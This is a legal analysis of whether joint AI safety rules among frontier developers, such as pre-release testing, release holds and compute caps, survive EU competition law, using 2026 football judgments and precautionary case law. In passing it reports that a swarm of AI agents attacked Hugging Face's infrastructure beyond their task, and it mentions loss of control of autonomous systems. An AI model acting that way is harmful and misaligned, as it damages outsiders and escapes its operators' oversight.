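# Testing Joint AI Safety Rules for Necessity and Proportionality under EU Competition Law

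## What the test asks and when it applies

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the main EU rule against competitors agreeing not to compete. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between undertakings (roughly, businesses), decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices that may affect trade between Member States and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Article 101(2) makes such agreements void, and Article 101(3) exempts some that bring proven benefits and give consumers a fair share of them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has developed a further, unwritten exemption. Since its *Wouters* judgment of 2002, the Court has accepted that an agreement can fall outside Article 101(1) altogether if it pursues a legitimate objective in the public interest and restricts competition no more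 than that objective requires.

For two decades, this public-interest exception mainly concerned professional bodies and sports federations. It now also concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because in September 2026 the heads of several of them said publicly that the industry should slow down. A joint safety rule is one that competing AI developers agree to follow to reduce a risk to the public. On its face, it is an agreement between rivals about how they will do business. No EU court has yet judged such a rule, so any claim about how the exception applies to AI is an argument by analogy. At present the analogy is mostly with football, because the current law comes from two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), decided on 30 April, and *Case C-428/23* (2026), decided on 9 July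 and known as *ROGON*.

### Whom the prohibition binds

An undertaking is any entity that offers goods or services on a market, whatever its legal form and whether or not it seeks a profit. A developer therefore gets no special treatment for being a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is. Article 101(1) TFEU can apply even if the companies sign nothing. In *CD Tondela* the Court of Justice repeated that it covers any coordination that deliberately substitutes practical cooperation for the risks of competition, because each business must decide its own market policy independently.

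Article 101(1) TFEU also covers a rule adopted through an industry forum. A body that brings together businesses active on a market is an association of undertakings, and the article covers its decisions just as it covers contracts between its members. In *ROGON*, the Court considered that even the Deutscher Fußball-Bund (DFB), the German football federation, could count as an association of undertakings, since clubs within it sell tickets, sponsorship and merchandise. The DFB is very different from a trade lobby, as it is an umbrella for 27 football associations with more than 25,000 clubs and 7 million members. A forum whose members sell access to competing AI models fits the definition more easily.

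Such a body falls entirely outside competition law only when it acts as a public authority. At the least, it must exercise a regulatory power that a Member State has expressly given it, act in the general interest and remain under that state's effective control. The German government told the Court at the hearing that the legislature had given the DFB no express authorisation, so the federation's rules remained subject to Article 101 TFEU. A forum that AI developers set up on their own initiative would be in the same position. Because the power must come from a Member State, an antitrust waiver from the US government would not exempt a joint rule from EU competition law.

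### Object and effect

An agreement can restrict competition by object or by effect. It does so by object when it is so harmful by its nature that nobody needs to prove its effects. Standard examples are price-fixing, limits on production capacity and the sharing out of customers. To establish a restriction by effect, an authority or claimant has to show that the agreement actually or potentially restricts competition. Courts consider object first and turn to effects only if they find no restriction by object. The Court of Justice interprets the object category strictly. In *CD Tondela*, it said that an agreement outside the classic cartels must have a "manifest anticompetitive rationale" to fall into that category.

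To decide whether that rationale is present, a court examines the agreement's content, its economic and legal context, and its objectives. "Objectives" here means the agreement's aims with regard to competition, assessed objectively. The parties' lack of intent to harm competition, or their pursuit of a legitimate goal, is therefore not decisive.

### From *Wouters* to the present formula

*Wouters* concerned a Netherlands Bar rule that forbade members to form partnerships with accountants. The bar's reasons were ethical, since lawyers owe clients independence and strict secrecy, and accountants did not have comparable duties. As Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* recounts, the Court accepted that the ban was a decision by an association of undertakings and could distort competition. The ban stopped lawyers and accountants from offering clients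 a combined service. But after considering the context, the Court found that the loss of competition was inherent in pursuing a legitimate objective and went no further than necessary. The ban was therefore permitted without the Treaty's own exemption. Four years later, in *Meca-Medina*, the Court applied the same test to the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules, refusing to treat them as "purely sporting" and therefore immune.

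Wolters Kluwer's commentator counted only six rulings from the Court on the exception before 21 December 2023, when three sports judgments narrowed it and made it unavailable for restrictions by object. The commentator, who had represented the complainants before the European Commission in one of the three disputes, called that exclusion wholly unnecessary and wondered whether it had made the exception practically obsolete. In a comment beneath the article, Steve Weatherill pointed out that the Court had applied the *Wouters* reasoning in 2017 to a measure with the "object or effect" of restricting competition, and he objected to the Court's pretending that the exclusion had always existed. His historical criticism is persuasive, but the Court repeated the exclusion in both judgments of 2026.

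*CD Tondela* concerns a no-poach agreement between Portuguese football clubs during the pandemic. The league suspended its season in March 2020 with ten rounds still to play. On 7 April the presidents of the first-division clubs agreed by videoconference not to hire any player who had unilaterally terminated his contract citing difficulties caused by COVID-19. Second-division clubs joined the next day, and the league announced the rule in press releases. The Portuguese competition authority suspended the rule in May 2020 and in 2022 found that it was a restriction by object. The clubs appealed, and the Portuguese court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which held that such an agreement is a restriction by object unless a specific examination of its content, aims and context shows why it should not be. If the Portuguese court finds only a restriction by effect, it must then consider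 the public-interest exception. The clubs can therefore still argue their case, although the Portuguese court doubted, when it made the reference, whether the rule was necessary and proportionate.

*ROGON* concerned the DFB's rules on players' agents. From April 2015 these rules required agents to register, made clubs and players disclose what they paid agents, barred commissions on the transfer of minors, and stopped agents from taking a share of a club's future transfer proceeds. The agents were not members of the DFB and had no say in the rules. Two agencies and the founder of one of them sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice whether the exception could cover rules that affect outsiders. The EU court said it could, provided that the rules meet every ordinary condition, and left the German court to check whether they do. This part of the ruling is helpful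 for AI because a rule that binds developers will also affect the businesses that build on their models and the firms that test them.

Both judgments state the test in nearly the same words. A restriction must first pursue one or more legitimate objectives in the public interest that are not in themselves anticompetitive. It must then be suitable for achieving those objectives, necessary, and proportionate in the strict sense. The party relying on the exception must prove all of this.

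| Older wording (*Wouters*, *Meca-Medina*) | Present wording (*CD Tondela*, *ROGON*) |
|---|---|
| The rule pursues a legitimate objective, seen in its overall context | Precondition: a legitimate objective in the public interest, not in itself anticompetitive |
| The restrictive effects are inherent in pursuing that objective | Suitability: the measure is capable of achieving the objective |
| The effects go no further than necessary | Necessity: no measure less restrictive of competition would be as effective |
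| Covered only by the general demand that the effects be proportionate | Proportionality in the strict sense: the harm to competition is not excessive for the objective, in particular by eliminating all competition |

The columns match only loosely. In paragraph 91 of *CD Tondela* the Court still refers to the "inherent effect" of the chosen means, which is the loss of competition that follows from those means themselves. The main change is in the last row. Under the older formula, a defendant who showed that nothing milder would work had largely established its defence. Now a measure can be the mildest one that works and still fail because it restricts competition too much. In *ROGON* the Court described this limb as a comparison with "the public interest in attaining" the objective, so the weight of the objective counts. That wording is promising for a rule against catastrophic risk, but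 the Court has never considered an objective of that size.

*CD Tondela* also held, at paragraph 95, that the exception is open to any conduct by which an association and its members coordinate, whatever its form. The Portuguese authority and the Commission had argued that it covers only rules that amount to a decision by an association. The judgments of December 2023 had referred to rules adopted by professional and sporting associations, and Wolters Kluwer's commentator thought this might exclude other private initiatives, such as agreements on sustainability standards. After *CD Tondela*, an agreement that developers reach with the backing of their forum qualifies for examination. It is less clear whether a deal among four chief executives without an association would also qualify. The general formula in both judgments refers to agreements between undertakings, which suggests that it would.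 However, the football league's president was on the call with the Portuguese clubs, and the Court relied on the league's involvement, so developers who want the exception would be wise to act through a forum.

### The object gate

The three limbs do not apply if the agreement restricts competition by object. The Court considers the harm from such agreements too great to be justified and proportionate, and leaves them only the exemption in Article 101(3) TFEU. In *CD Tondela*, the Portuguese court had found that the no-poach agreement also kept squads stable, so that the season could resume with fair matches. The Court allowed it to give weight to this because stable squads serve competition on the pitch. At paragraph 87, however, the Court warned that an agreement is in a fundamentally different position if its other aims are legitimate but neutral for competition. Preventing an AI catastrophe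 looks like a neutral aim in this sense. An emergency does not suspend the rule either. The pandemic did not in itself justify an exception, although the Portuguese court had to take its effects on the sector into account when assessing the context. Developers would have to explain, based on how their market works, why the agreement is not harmful by nature before its potential to save lives could be considered.

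Agreements that limit output or technical development are most at risk. Article 101(1)(b) TFEU names those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and the Court lists limits on production capacity among the classic cartels. The nearest precedent for an agreement to restrain technology is the Commission's car emissions decision of July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had coordinated on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and on the distance a car should cover between refills. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and their coordination removed the competitive pressure to use it. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object and fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total; Daimler had reported the arrangement and paid nothing. Unlike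 companies adopting a safety rule, the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, and because they settled, no court tested the Commission's reasoning. Even so, the decision shows that rivals can commit a restriction by object by agreeing to limit their engineering, even if they leave prices and volumes alone. The Commission told the carmakers that other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, raised no concern.

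### The proposals of autumn 2026

*Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, examined fourteen forms of cooperation in AI development, looked for tensions with EU competition law and suggested ways to ease them. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) considered whether antitrust law might prevent one.

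The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their task. His plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, governments try to bring authoritarian states in. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training, and he conceded that some useful forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support.

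The second step is the one that raises issues under Article 101 TFEU. The US law firm Holland & Knight interprets it as including capability checkpoints, which a model must pass before further development or release, and limits on training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Competition law treats a checkpoint quite differently from a ceiling on computing power, so the legal analysis depends heavily on which of them developers choose.

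Rivals answered within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly notes that neither reply endorses the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The two main proponents differed on the law. Amodei wanted the US government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". On the EU, Constantin (2026) remarked in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that "Europe has nobody to ask". That is nearly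 right. *ROGON* shows that a Member State can confer regulatory power on a private body, but only with a public mandate and continuing state control, which is much more than a waiver.

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition. The Indian Express explains that the claim depends on the companies having decided this together, since any one of them may slow down by itself. The plaintiffs say a collective decision could leave subscribers paying the same price for fewer improvements.

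The case is under US law and has no binding force in Europe, though the American categories are similar to the EU's. US courts condemn a bare agreement to restrict output without examining its actual effects, and Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save one. Courts examine other restraints more fully. An EU claimant could use the same theory of harm and would not have to show that the public replies of 12 September formed a contract, since a concerted practice is enough. It is doubtful that the replies amount even to that, because the four executives agreed only with a general sentiment and none of them named a limit, a date or a model.

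Reactions in Europe have centred on who would gain. The French developer Mistral said that "some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position". An agreement that shuts rivals out can itself be a restriction by object, so Mistral's complaint also points to a legal risk. *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, by Stijn Huijts of the law firm Geradin Partners, is one of the first analyses under Article 101 TFEU. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible so long as they do not impede entry or expansion, and he distinguishes them from coordination designed to limit output or protect incumbents. Enforcers have not yet taken a position. Perlman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, reported on 17 September that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether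 they were a problem. The EU antitrust chief's view in that headline, that competition makes AI safer, directly contradicts Amodei's premise that a commercial race makes the risks worse.

By November Amodei had shifted his focus to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlined a law that would include testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits, and described Anthropic's own measures as voluntary and unilateral. Article 101 TFEU does not apply to a company that really acts alone. Joint action was still under discussion, however. The same month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate whether a coordinated slowdown in releasing new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

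### Three model rules

The answer depends on exactly what the developers agree to. The proposals so far are too vague to test, so three hypothetical rules are more useful. In each, competing frontier developers adopt the rule through an industry forum with no public powers.

Rule A requires every member to have an independent evaluator test each new frontier model before release, with the results published. The rule borrows from Amodei's first step but turns a unilateral promise into a joint one. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei wants evaluators to publish without editorial control by Anthropic, which could remove sensitive information but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. However, the commentator thezvi complained in December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the labs were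 not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, in part to protect intellectual property. Rule A should pass the object gate because, although testing takes time and money, no member promises to build or sell less, and publication gives customers another way to compare models.

Rule B is a release hold. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a level of measured ability in a dangerous field, no member may release it until an independent evaluator has verified stated safeguards. Holland & Knight gives a similar example of a checkpoint, in which a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain rate of success would first have to satisfy alignment certifications. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports a similar suggestion from Musk, who thought research itself was unlikely to slow but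 said companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. Customers cannot buy the model during a hold, and a claimant will argue that this limits production. Rule B probably restricts competition by effect only, because each developer can end its own hold by meeting the safeguards and has good reason to do so before its rivals. That argument would fail if the members had to wait for one another.

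Rule C is a joint limit on the size of training runs. For twelve months, no member may start a run that uses more than an agreed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. The ceiling applies however good a developer's safeguards are. Like the carmakers, the members have agreed how far their engineering will go, and the words "technical development" in Article 101(1)(b) TFEU describe the agreement almost exactly. A court would probably find a restriction by object. The developers could reply that the ceiling is temporary and the circumstances are exceptional, which are the kind of facts the Portuguese court must weigh in *CD Tondela*. But the Portuguese clubs could also argue that their agreement protected a form of competition, and it is hard to see an equivalent argument for Rule C.

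## Stating an objective that a court will accept

A court judges suitability, necessity and proportionality against the stated objective, so its wording matters at every later step of the test. A single agreement may need more than one objective. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026) that a court examines separately each set of provisions that pursues a distinct objective or has a distinct effect, unless the provisions are inseparable or some merely support others. If developers combined Rule A's pre-release testing with a promise not to hire each other's researchers, the public benefit of testing could not justify the hiring ban.

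### Aims the Court has accepted and refused

The Court has no closed list of legitimate objectives. It rejects aims that are purely economic or in themselves anticompetitive, and most of those it has accepted concern the conduct of a profession or a sport. The closest to AI safety is road safety, in *API* (2014). An Italian body made up mainly of industry representatives had set minimum operating costs that haulage prices had to cover, supposedly so that hauliers under price pressure would not neglect safety. This argument closely resembles the claim that a commercial race makes AI developers careless. The Court accepted that road safety may be a legitimate objective but found minimum costs unsuited to achieving it.

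| Aim | Case | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Proper practice of the legal profession | *Wouters* (2002) | Accepted |
| Athletes' health and fair sport | *Meca-Medina* (2006) | Accepted |
| Road safety | *API* (2014) | Accepted as an aim, but the measure failed |
| Regular running of sporting competitions | *Diarra* (2024), on players who end their contracts early | Accepted as an aim, but the rules went too far |
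| Ethical standards for players' agents; protection of inexperienced players | *RRC Sports* (2026) | Accepted as aims; a German court must judge most of the rules |
| Correcting market anomalies | *RRC Sports* (2026) | Refused as purely economic |
| Stable contracts between agents and their clients | *RRC Sports* (2026), under the freedom to provide services | Refused as purely economic |

### The economic line in *RRC Sports*

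The Court decided *RRC Sports* on 16 July 2026, a week after *ROGON*. FIFA, football's world governing body, had adopted worldwide rules for players' agents in December 2022. The rules cap agents' fees, limit how far agents may act for several parties to the same transfer, and require them to hold a FIFA licence and report their deals. An agent and his company, RRC Sports, asked the Regional Court in Mainz to block 13 of the provisions. According to Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem*, the Mainz court was unsure whether the exception could cover rules that are economic and do not concern the running of competitions.

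*El TJUE y el Reglamento sobre Agentes de Fútbol*, by the lawyer Chaparro Yedro, lists FIFA's reasons as higher ethical standards, fewer conflicts of interest, protection for players and coaches who know little about transfers, good service at fair and uniform fees, and greater financial transparency. The Court accepted some of FIFA's reasons and refused others. *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations’ Governance* (Batchelor, Terra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Court held, at paragraph 184, that remedying market anomalies is purely economic and therefore not a public-interest objective. White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU* gives the anomalies as unequal information and a lack of transparency about pay. Fixing what economists would call market failures is therefore not enough under this exception, even if many people would think it in the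 public interest.

At paragraph 188 the Court accepted four other aims: setting minimum professional and ethical standards, protecting clients from unethical behaviour, protecting inexperienced players, and keeping squads together during a season. Batchelor and colleagues note that such aims can be legitimate without a direct link to sporting competitions. This matters for AI because it means the exception is not confined to keeping matches fair.

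A rule about money can serve a non-economic aim. The Court thought FIFA's cap on fees could help protect clients from agents with conflicting interests. It reasoned similarly on the same day in *CONI*, a case about Italian football's 24-month bans on two former Juventus directors over false accounts. White & Case explains that the Court accepted the proper conduct of competitions as the objective, because clubs that inflate their finances can distort transfers and the make-up of teams. The Court decided *CONI* under the free-movement rules, so the case is only an analogy for Article 101 TFEU.

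The same word can also describe either a legitimate aim or a purely economic one. Keeping a squad stable for a season was a legitimate aim, while keeping an agent's contract with a client stable was purely economic. Both involve holding people to their contracts, but they seem to differ in who benefits. A stable squad protects the fairness of a competition for everyone in it, whereas a stable agency contract mainly protects the agent's business. Developers can ask who benefits from the aim in their own draft. If the only identifiable beneficiaries are the members, the aim is probably economic.

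A court is less certain to accept procedural aims. FIFA argued that its limits on approaching other agents' clients gave players a clear period in which to choose an agent. Latham & Watkins' *The CJEU's Next Wave on Sports and Competition* (2026) reads the Court as doubting that "clarity" is a legitimate objective, while White & Case treats the clear period as a non-economic aim that FIFA pursued inconsistently. Chaparro Yedro's account suggests that the Court left the point open. However, the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary of *RRC Sports*, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-209/23* (2026), lists a uniform legal framework under a single supervisor among the aims that might justify restricting services, if the framework gives clients and agents more protection. An AI forum should therefore name the harm that its standards prevent, rather than offer "common standards"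 as an objective in its own right.

White & Case also reads paragraph 188 as showing that FIFA could pursue these aims without a mandate from any public authority. An AI forum needs this finding, since it too would be appointing itself to protect the public. But FIFA has governed football for over a century. In *CD Tondela*, the Court of Justice of the European Union distinguished the clubs' own pact from rules that sporting associations make under their statutes and under missions that public authorities entrust to them or recognise. A new AI forum would look more like the clubs. Writing a safety mission into the forum's statutes before adopting any rule would help. Developers could also argue that they would be limiting dangers from their own products, which FIFA could not argue because it was regulating other people's businesses.

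### Candidate objectives for an AI rule

The EU legislature has already recognised the dangers of advanced AI as a public concern. Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Recital 110, which is explanatory and not binding, gives examples including help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and unintended problems of control.

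The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. A court could hardly call an aim illegitimate when the legislature obliges companies to pursue it. But the Act's definition of systemic risk does not authorise competitors to act together. Developers also should not copy the whole definition into their agreement, because a rule that claimed to protect "society as a whole" would give a court nothing specific to test.

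**Preventing mass-casualty attacks** is the safest objective. It concerns public health and public security, both of which are Treaty grounds on which Member States may restrict free movement. If athletes' health and road safety qualify, protection from a biological attack should too. A claimant may argue that security is the state's task, but the finding about FIFA's mandate weakens that argument. The members should state in the text what kind of attack they have in mind and how a model could contribute to it.

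**Protecting critical infrastructure** should also qualify if the objective is worded carefully. The best authority is *Campus Oil* (1984), a free-movement case in which Ireland made petroleum importers buy part of their supplies from a state-owned refinery. The Court held that securing a minimum supply of petroleum went beyond purely economic considerations, because a country's institutions and essential services depend on it. The stated objective should therefore be to keep electricity, water or hospital care available to the people who need them. Protecting the operators' revenue would be an economic objective, and so would protecting the developers' own data centres.

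**Keeping control of autonomous systems** is a public-interest aim only if losing control would endanger other people. Every company wants its products to follow instructions, and an unreliable product is primarily a commercial problem. The attack on Hugging Face shows how it can also become a public one, because the attack harmed an outsider. The objective should refer to systems that act outside their operator's instructions in ways that threaten life or essential services. "Control" or "alignment" alone would be too vague, because developers disagree about what those words mean.

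**"Buying time for safety research"** is too vague to test. Any delay buys time, so a court could not say whether a given delay was suitable or longer than necessary. The phrase also describes a means rather than an end, because the public gains nothing from the time itself. Developers could fix both problems by naming the research and the danger it addresses. For example, they could propose a delay that lasts until an evaluator has checked whether safeguards against biological misuse withstand attempts to bypass them. The objective would then be preventing biological attacks, and the court could assess the delay under the three limbs.

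**"Ending the race"** is both vague and anticompetitive as an objective, because competition law treats a race between rivals to build better products as competition. It therefore fails the precondition. A claimant would also quote it as evidence of a restriction by object. Supporters of a slowdown usually mean that they want to end the pressure to neglect safety. If so, the agreement should name the neglected precaution and the harm that results.

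**"Stopping free-riding on safety spending"** is an economic aim. The argument is that a company that pays for careful testing loses customers to one that does not, so nobody tests enough. This may well be true, but it describes a market failure much like the ones FIFA wanted to correct. Developers can better use the argument to explain why voluntary measures by single companies would not achieve the safety objective, and to support an exemption under Article 101(3), which depends on economic benefits. Batchelor and colleagues report that the Court, at paragraph 224 of *RRC Sports*, thought that limiting agents' ability to profit from market anomalies could imply efficiency gains.

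For Rule B, the release hold, an objective along these lines would avoid the main problems:

> The members adopt this rule to reduce two risks to the public. The first is that a member's model gives substantial help to a person preparing a biological or chemical attack that could cause mass casualties. The second is that a member's model, through misuse or by acting outside its operator's instructions, disrupts electricity, water or hospital care on a large scale.

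The text names the harms, the people at risk and how a model could cause each harm. It does not mention the pace of development, the members' costs or their position in the market. If the release hold covered only biological capabilities, the members should delete the second risk, because they could not show that the rule addresses it.

### The objection that incumbents want protection

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, and the Canadian developer Cohere have objected, much as Mistral has, that the companies asking for restraint are already ahead and would benefit if nobody could catch up. The objection makes commercial sense, because a leader loses little from a limit it has already passed and can spread the cost of outside testing over far more customers than a new entrant can.

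Courts judge an agreement by its objective aims, a principle the Court of Justice of the European Union developed mainly to stop companies from excusing themselves with good intentions. In a 2008 case, Irish beef processors had arranged to pay some processors to leave the market, and the Court treated their aim of rescuing an industry in crisis as irrelevant. In *CD Tondela*, the Court agreed that the Portuguese court could infer an anticompetitive aim from the content of the clubs' agreement. A well-drafted objective would therefore not save Rule C if the rule's terms simply limit how much everyone may develop.

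The principle also helps developers, because a claimant cannot win merely by showing that the developers hoped to gain commercially. However, courts may consider motive. In *Cartes Bancaires* (2014), a network of French banks defended charges that fell heavily on new entrants as a way to stop free-riding on the network. The Court rejected the lower court's reasoning for finding a restriction by object. It also said that intention is not a necessary factor, but that authorities and courts may take it into account. The case went back to the lower court, which in 2016 upheld the finding that the charges restricted competition by effect. An internal message describing a release hold as a way to keep Mistral out would be admissible and damaging.

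The answer is weakest when the rule's terms favour the incumbents. In *RRC Sports* the Court found that FIFA's limits on approaching clients restricted competition by object because they protected agents who already had exclusive contracts. Macfarlanes explains that even for the aims the Court accepted, the German court must check whether FIFA's rules have been diverted to purely economic goals. A release hold could easily have the same flaw. If it applied only to new models, a leader that had already released a model above the threshold could keep selling it while a challenger with an equally capable model had to wait. Developers would find it hard to explain why only the challenger's model was dangerous. The hold should therefore require the same safeguards for the members' existing models.

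Developers should also confine the rule to their own models. In *Hilti* (1991), a dominant maker of nail guns claimed that it had restricted rival suppliers because their nails were unsafe in its tools. The EU's lower court replied that it was not a dominant company's task to eliminate products it considers dangerous on its own initiative, because the authorities were there to enforce safety law. *Hilti* arose under Article 102 TFEU, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Under the same article, according to *RRC Sports*, a dominant association may abuse its position by using its regulatory power to steer competition in line with its members' economic interests. FIFA's dominance came from its power to regulate, supervise and punish. A voluntary AI forum would not start with such power, but it could acquire some if large customers refused to buy models that the forum had not approved.

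## Proving that the risk is real

Developers have to prove that the danger they want to prevent exists, even if they have defined it precisely. Nobody had to prove the danger in *CD Tondela*, because the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic four weeks before the Portuguese clubs made their agreement. The dispute was only about what the pandemic justified. AI developers, by contrast, would be defending a rule meant to prevent harms that have mostly not happened yet.

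### Who must prove what

Once a claimant or competition authority has proved that the rule restricts competition, the burden of proof passes to the developers. At paragraph 94 of *CD Tondela*, the Court of Justice of the European Union required the party relying on the exception to show, with "convincing arguments and evidence", that all the conditions are met. The national court must then examine in depth whether the rule is suitable, necessary and proportionate, and the developers lose if the court remains undecided on the evidence.

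The Court has not said how convincing the evidence must be. Regulation 1/2003, which governs the enforcement of Article 101 TFEU, leaves the standard of proof to national law, within the limits of general EU principles. Two national courts could therefore reach different conclusions on the same evidence. Developers that sell throughout the EU could face claims in several countries, so they should prepare for the strictest court.

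### How much deference survives from *Wouters*

The Court asked for much less in *Wouters* (2002), where it upheld the Netherlands Bar's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants. It reasoned from the different duties of the two professions and did not require the Bar to show that any lawyer had betrayed a client after entering such a partnership. It took part of its description of accountants, who certified clients' accounts for the benefit of outsiders, from the Bar's own written observations, although it also cited a Commission green paper on conflicts between auditing and advising. It upheld the ban because the Bar "could reasonably have considered" it necessary, even though some other Member States allowed such partnerships.

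Under that standard, developers would only have to show that a sensible forum could believe a release hold was necessary, but they should not rely on it. The Court's statement of the test in *CD Tondela* contains no such phrase, and the test depends on whether an equally effective and less restrictive measure actually exists. Clifford Chance's *Can a No-Poach Agreement Be Justified?* (2026) considers this test closer to the strict requirement of indispensability in Article 101(3) TFEU than to the older case law, and concludes that the burden may be higher than people had assumed. The law firm adds that abstract references to "integrity" or "stability" will not be enough. A reference to "safety" is just as abstract, so it would probably not be enough either.

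The Bar also had a special status because a Dutch statute entrusted it with regulating lawyers. The Court stressed that each Member State was in principle free to regulate the legal profession, so some of its deference was to the Netherlands. Janssen and Kloosterhuis, in *The Wouters case law, special for a different reason?* (2016), thought that government involvement had probably been decisive in the cases up to then. *RRC Sports* has since allowed FIFA to pursue public-interest aims without a public mandate, but allowing a private body to pursue an aim does not mean trusting its account of the facts.

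Some deference probably remains on technical choices, such as which of two respected tests the members should use. It is much less likely to remain on whether the danger exists, because the whole defence depends on that fact.

### Hypothetical risks and incompletely proven ones

EU courts have long dealt with scientifically uncertain hazards, mostly in cases about food, medicine and public health. Those cases concern measures by public authorities, and none applied Article 101 TFEU, but they are still the best guide to what a court would accept as proof of an uncertain danger.

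The leading case is *Pfizer* (2002). For many years farmers had added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Since the 1970s scientists had warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and that the resistance could pass to people, notably through food, leaving doctors without drugs they needed against dangerous diseases. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, banned four of these antibiotics, although nobody had proved that their use in feed caused resistance in humans. Pfizer was the only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin. It sued and accused the EU institutions of pursuing "zero risk".

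The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), an authority may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but there must be a real risk, meaning some probability that the harm will occur. It cannot act on "mere conjecture" that nobody has verified scientifically. A risk assessment need not supply "conclusive scientific evidence" of the risk or the seriousness of its effects, according to the judgment as quoted in *Precautionary principle*, an article on this case law.

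A risk is hypothetical if the only support for it is that someone can describe it and it can't be ruled out. A risk is incompletely proven if there is a known route to harm and data support at least some of the steps, even if one step remains unproven. In *Pfizer* the unproven step was the link between antibiotics in feed and resistance in people. That was a large gap, but the warnings came from decades of research and from bodies such as the World Health Organization.

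In *Pfizer*, the EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk from virginiamycin and had not advised a ban. The court allowed the Council to disagree, provided that it carefully and impartially examined all the relevant aspects, including the committee's reasoning. In the companion case, *Alpharma*, the Council had banned another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without consulting the committee about it. The court accepted this because research already existed on other antibiotics of the same class. Developers could similarly argue that tests on one model are evidence about another with similar abilities. But they would need to show the similarity, because two models with similar scores may have different safeguards.

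Denmark lost a similar argument in the Court of Justice's *Commission v Denmark* (2003). It allowed foods with added vitamins or minerals only if the additions met a nutritional need, as iodine in salt does. Denmark argued that high doses can be harmful and that a danger to health could not be ruled out because scientists could not yet set safe limits. The Court agreed that a state has particularly wide discretion where the science is uncertain, and that it may require authorisation before a product goes on sale. But a state that bans a product must first use the latest scientific data to assess in detail how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, and this assessment cannot rest on "purely hypothetical considerations".

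Denmark did cite studies showing toxic effects from vitamins A, D and B6, even at fairly low doses. But the Court found its policy disproportionate because it covered every vitamin and mineral without distinguishing between them or between levels of risk. By the same reasoning, developers need separate proof for each danger. Good evidence that models can carry out cyberattacks would not justify holding back a model because of its biological knowledge.

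The judgment also helps developers because the Court said that a state may consider the cumulative effect of several sources of a nutrient, including reasonably foreseeable future sources. By analogy, developers could assess the combined effect of several capable models on the market and would not have to show that any single release would cause a catastrophe. The Court took the same general approach in *Greenham and Abel* (2004), which also concerned fortified foods. Authorities could refuse authorisation only after a detailed assessment had demonstrated a genuine risk, but they did not have to wait for full proof.

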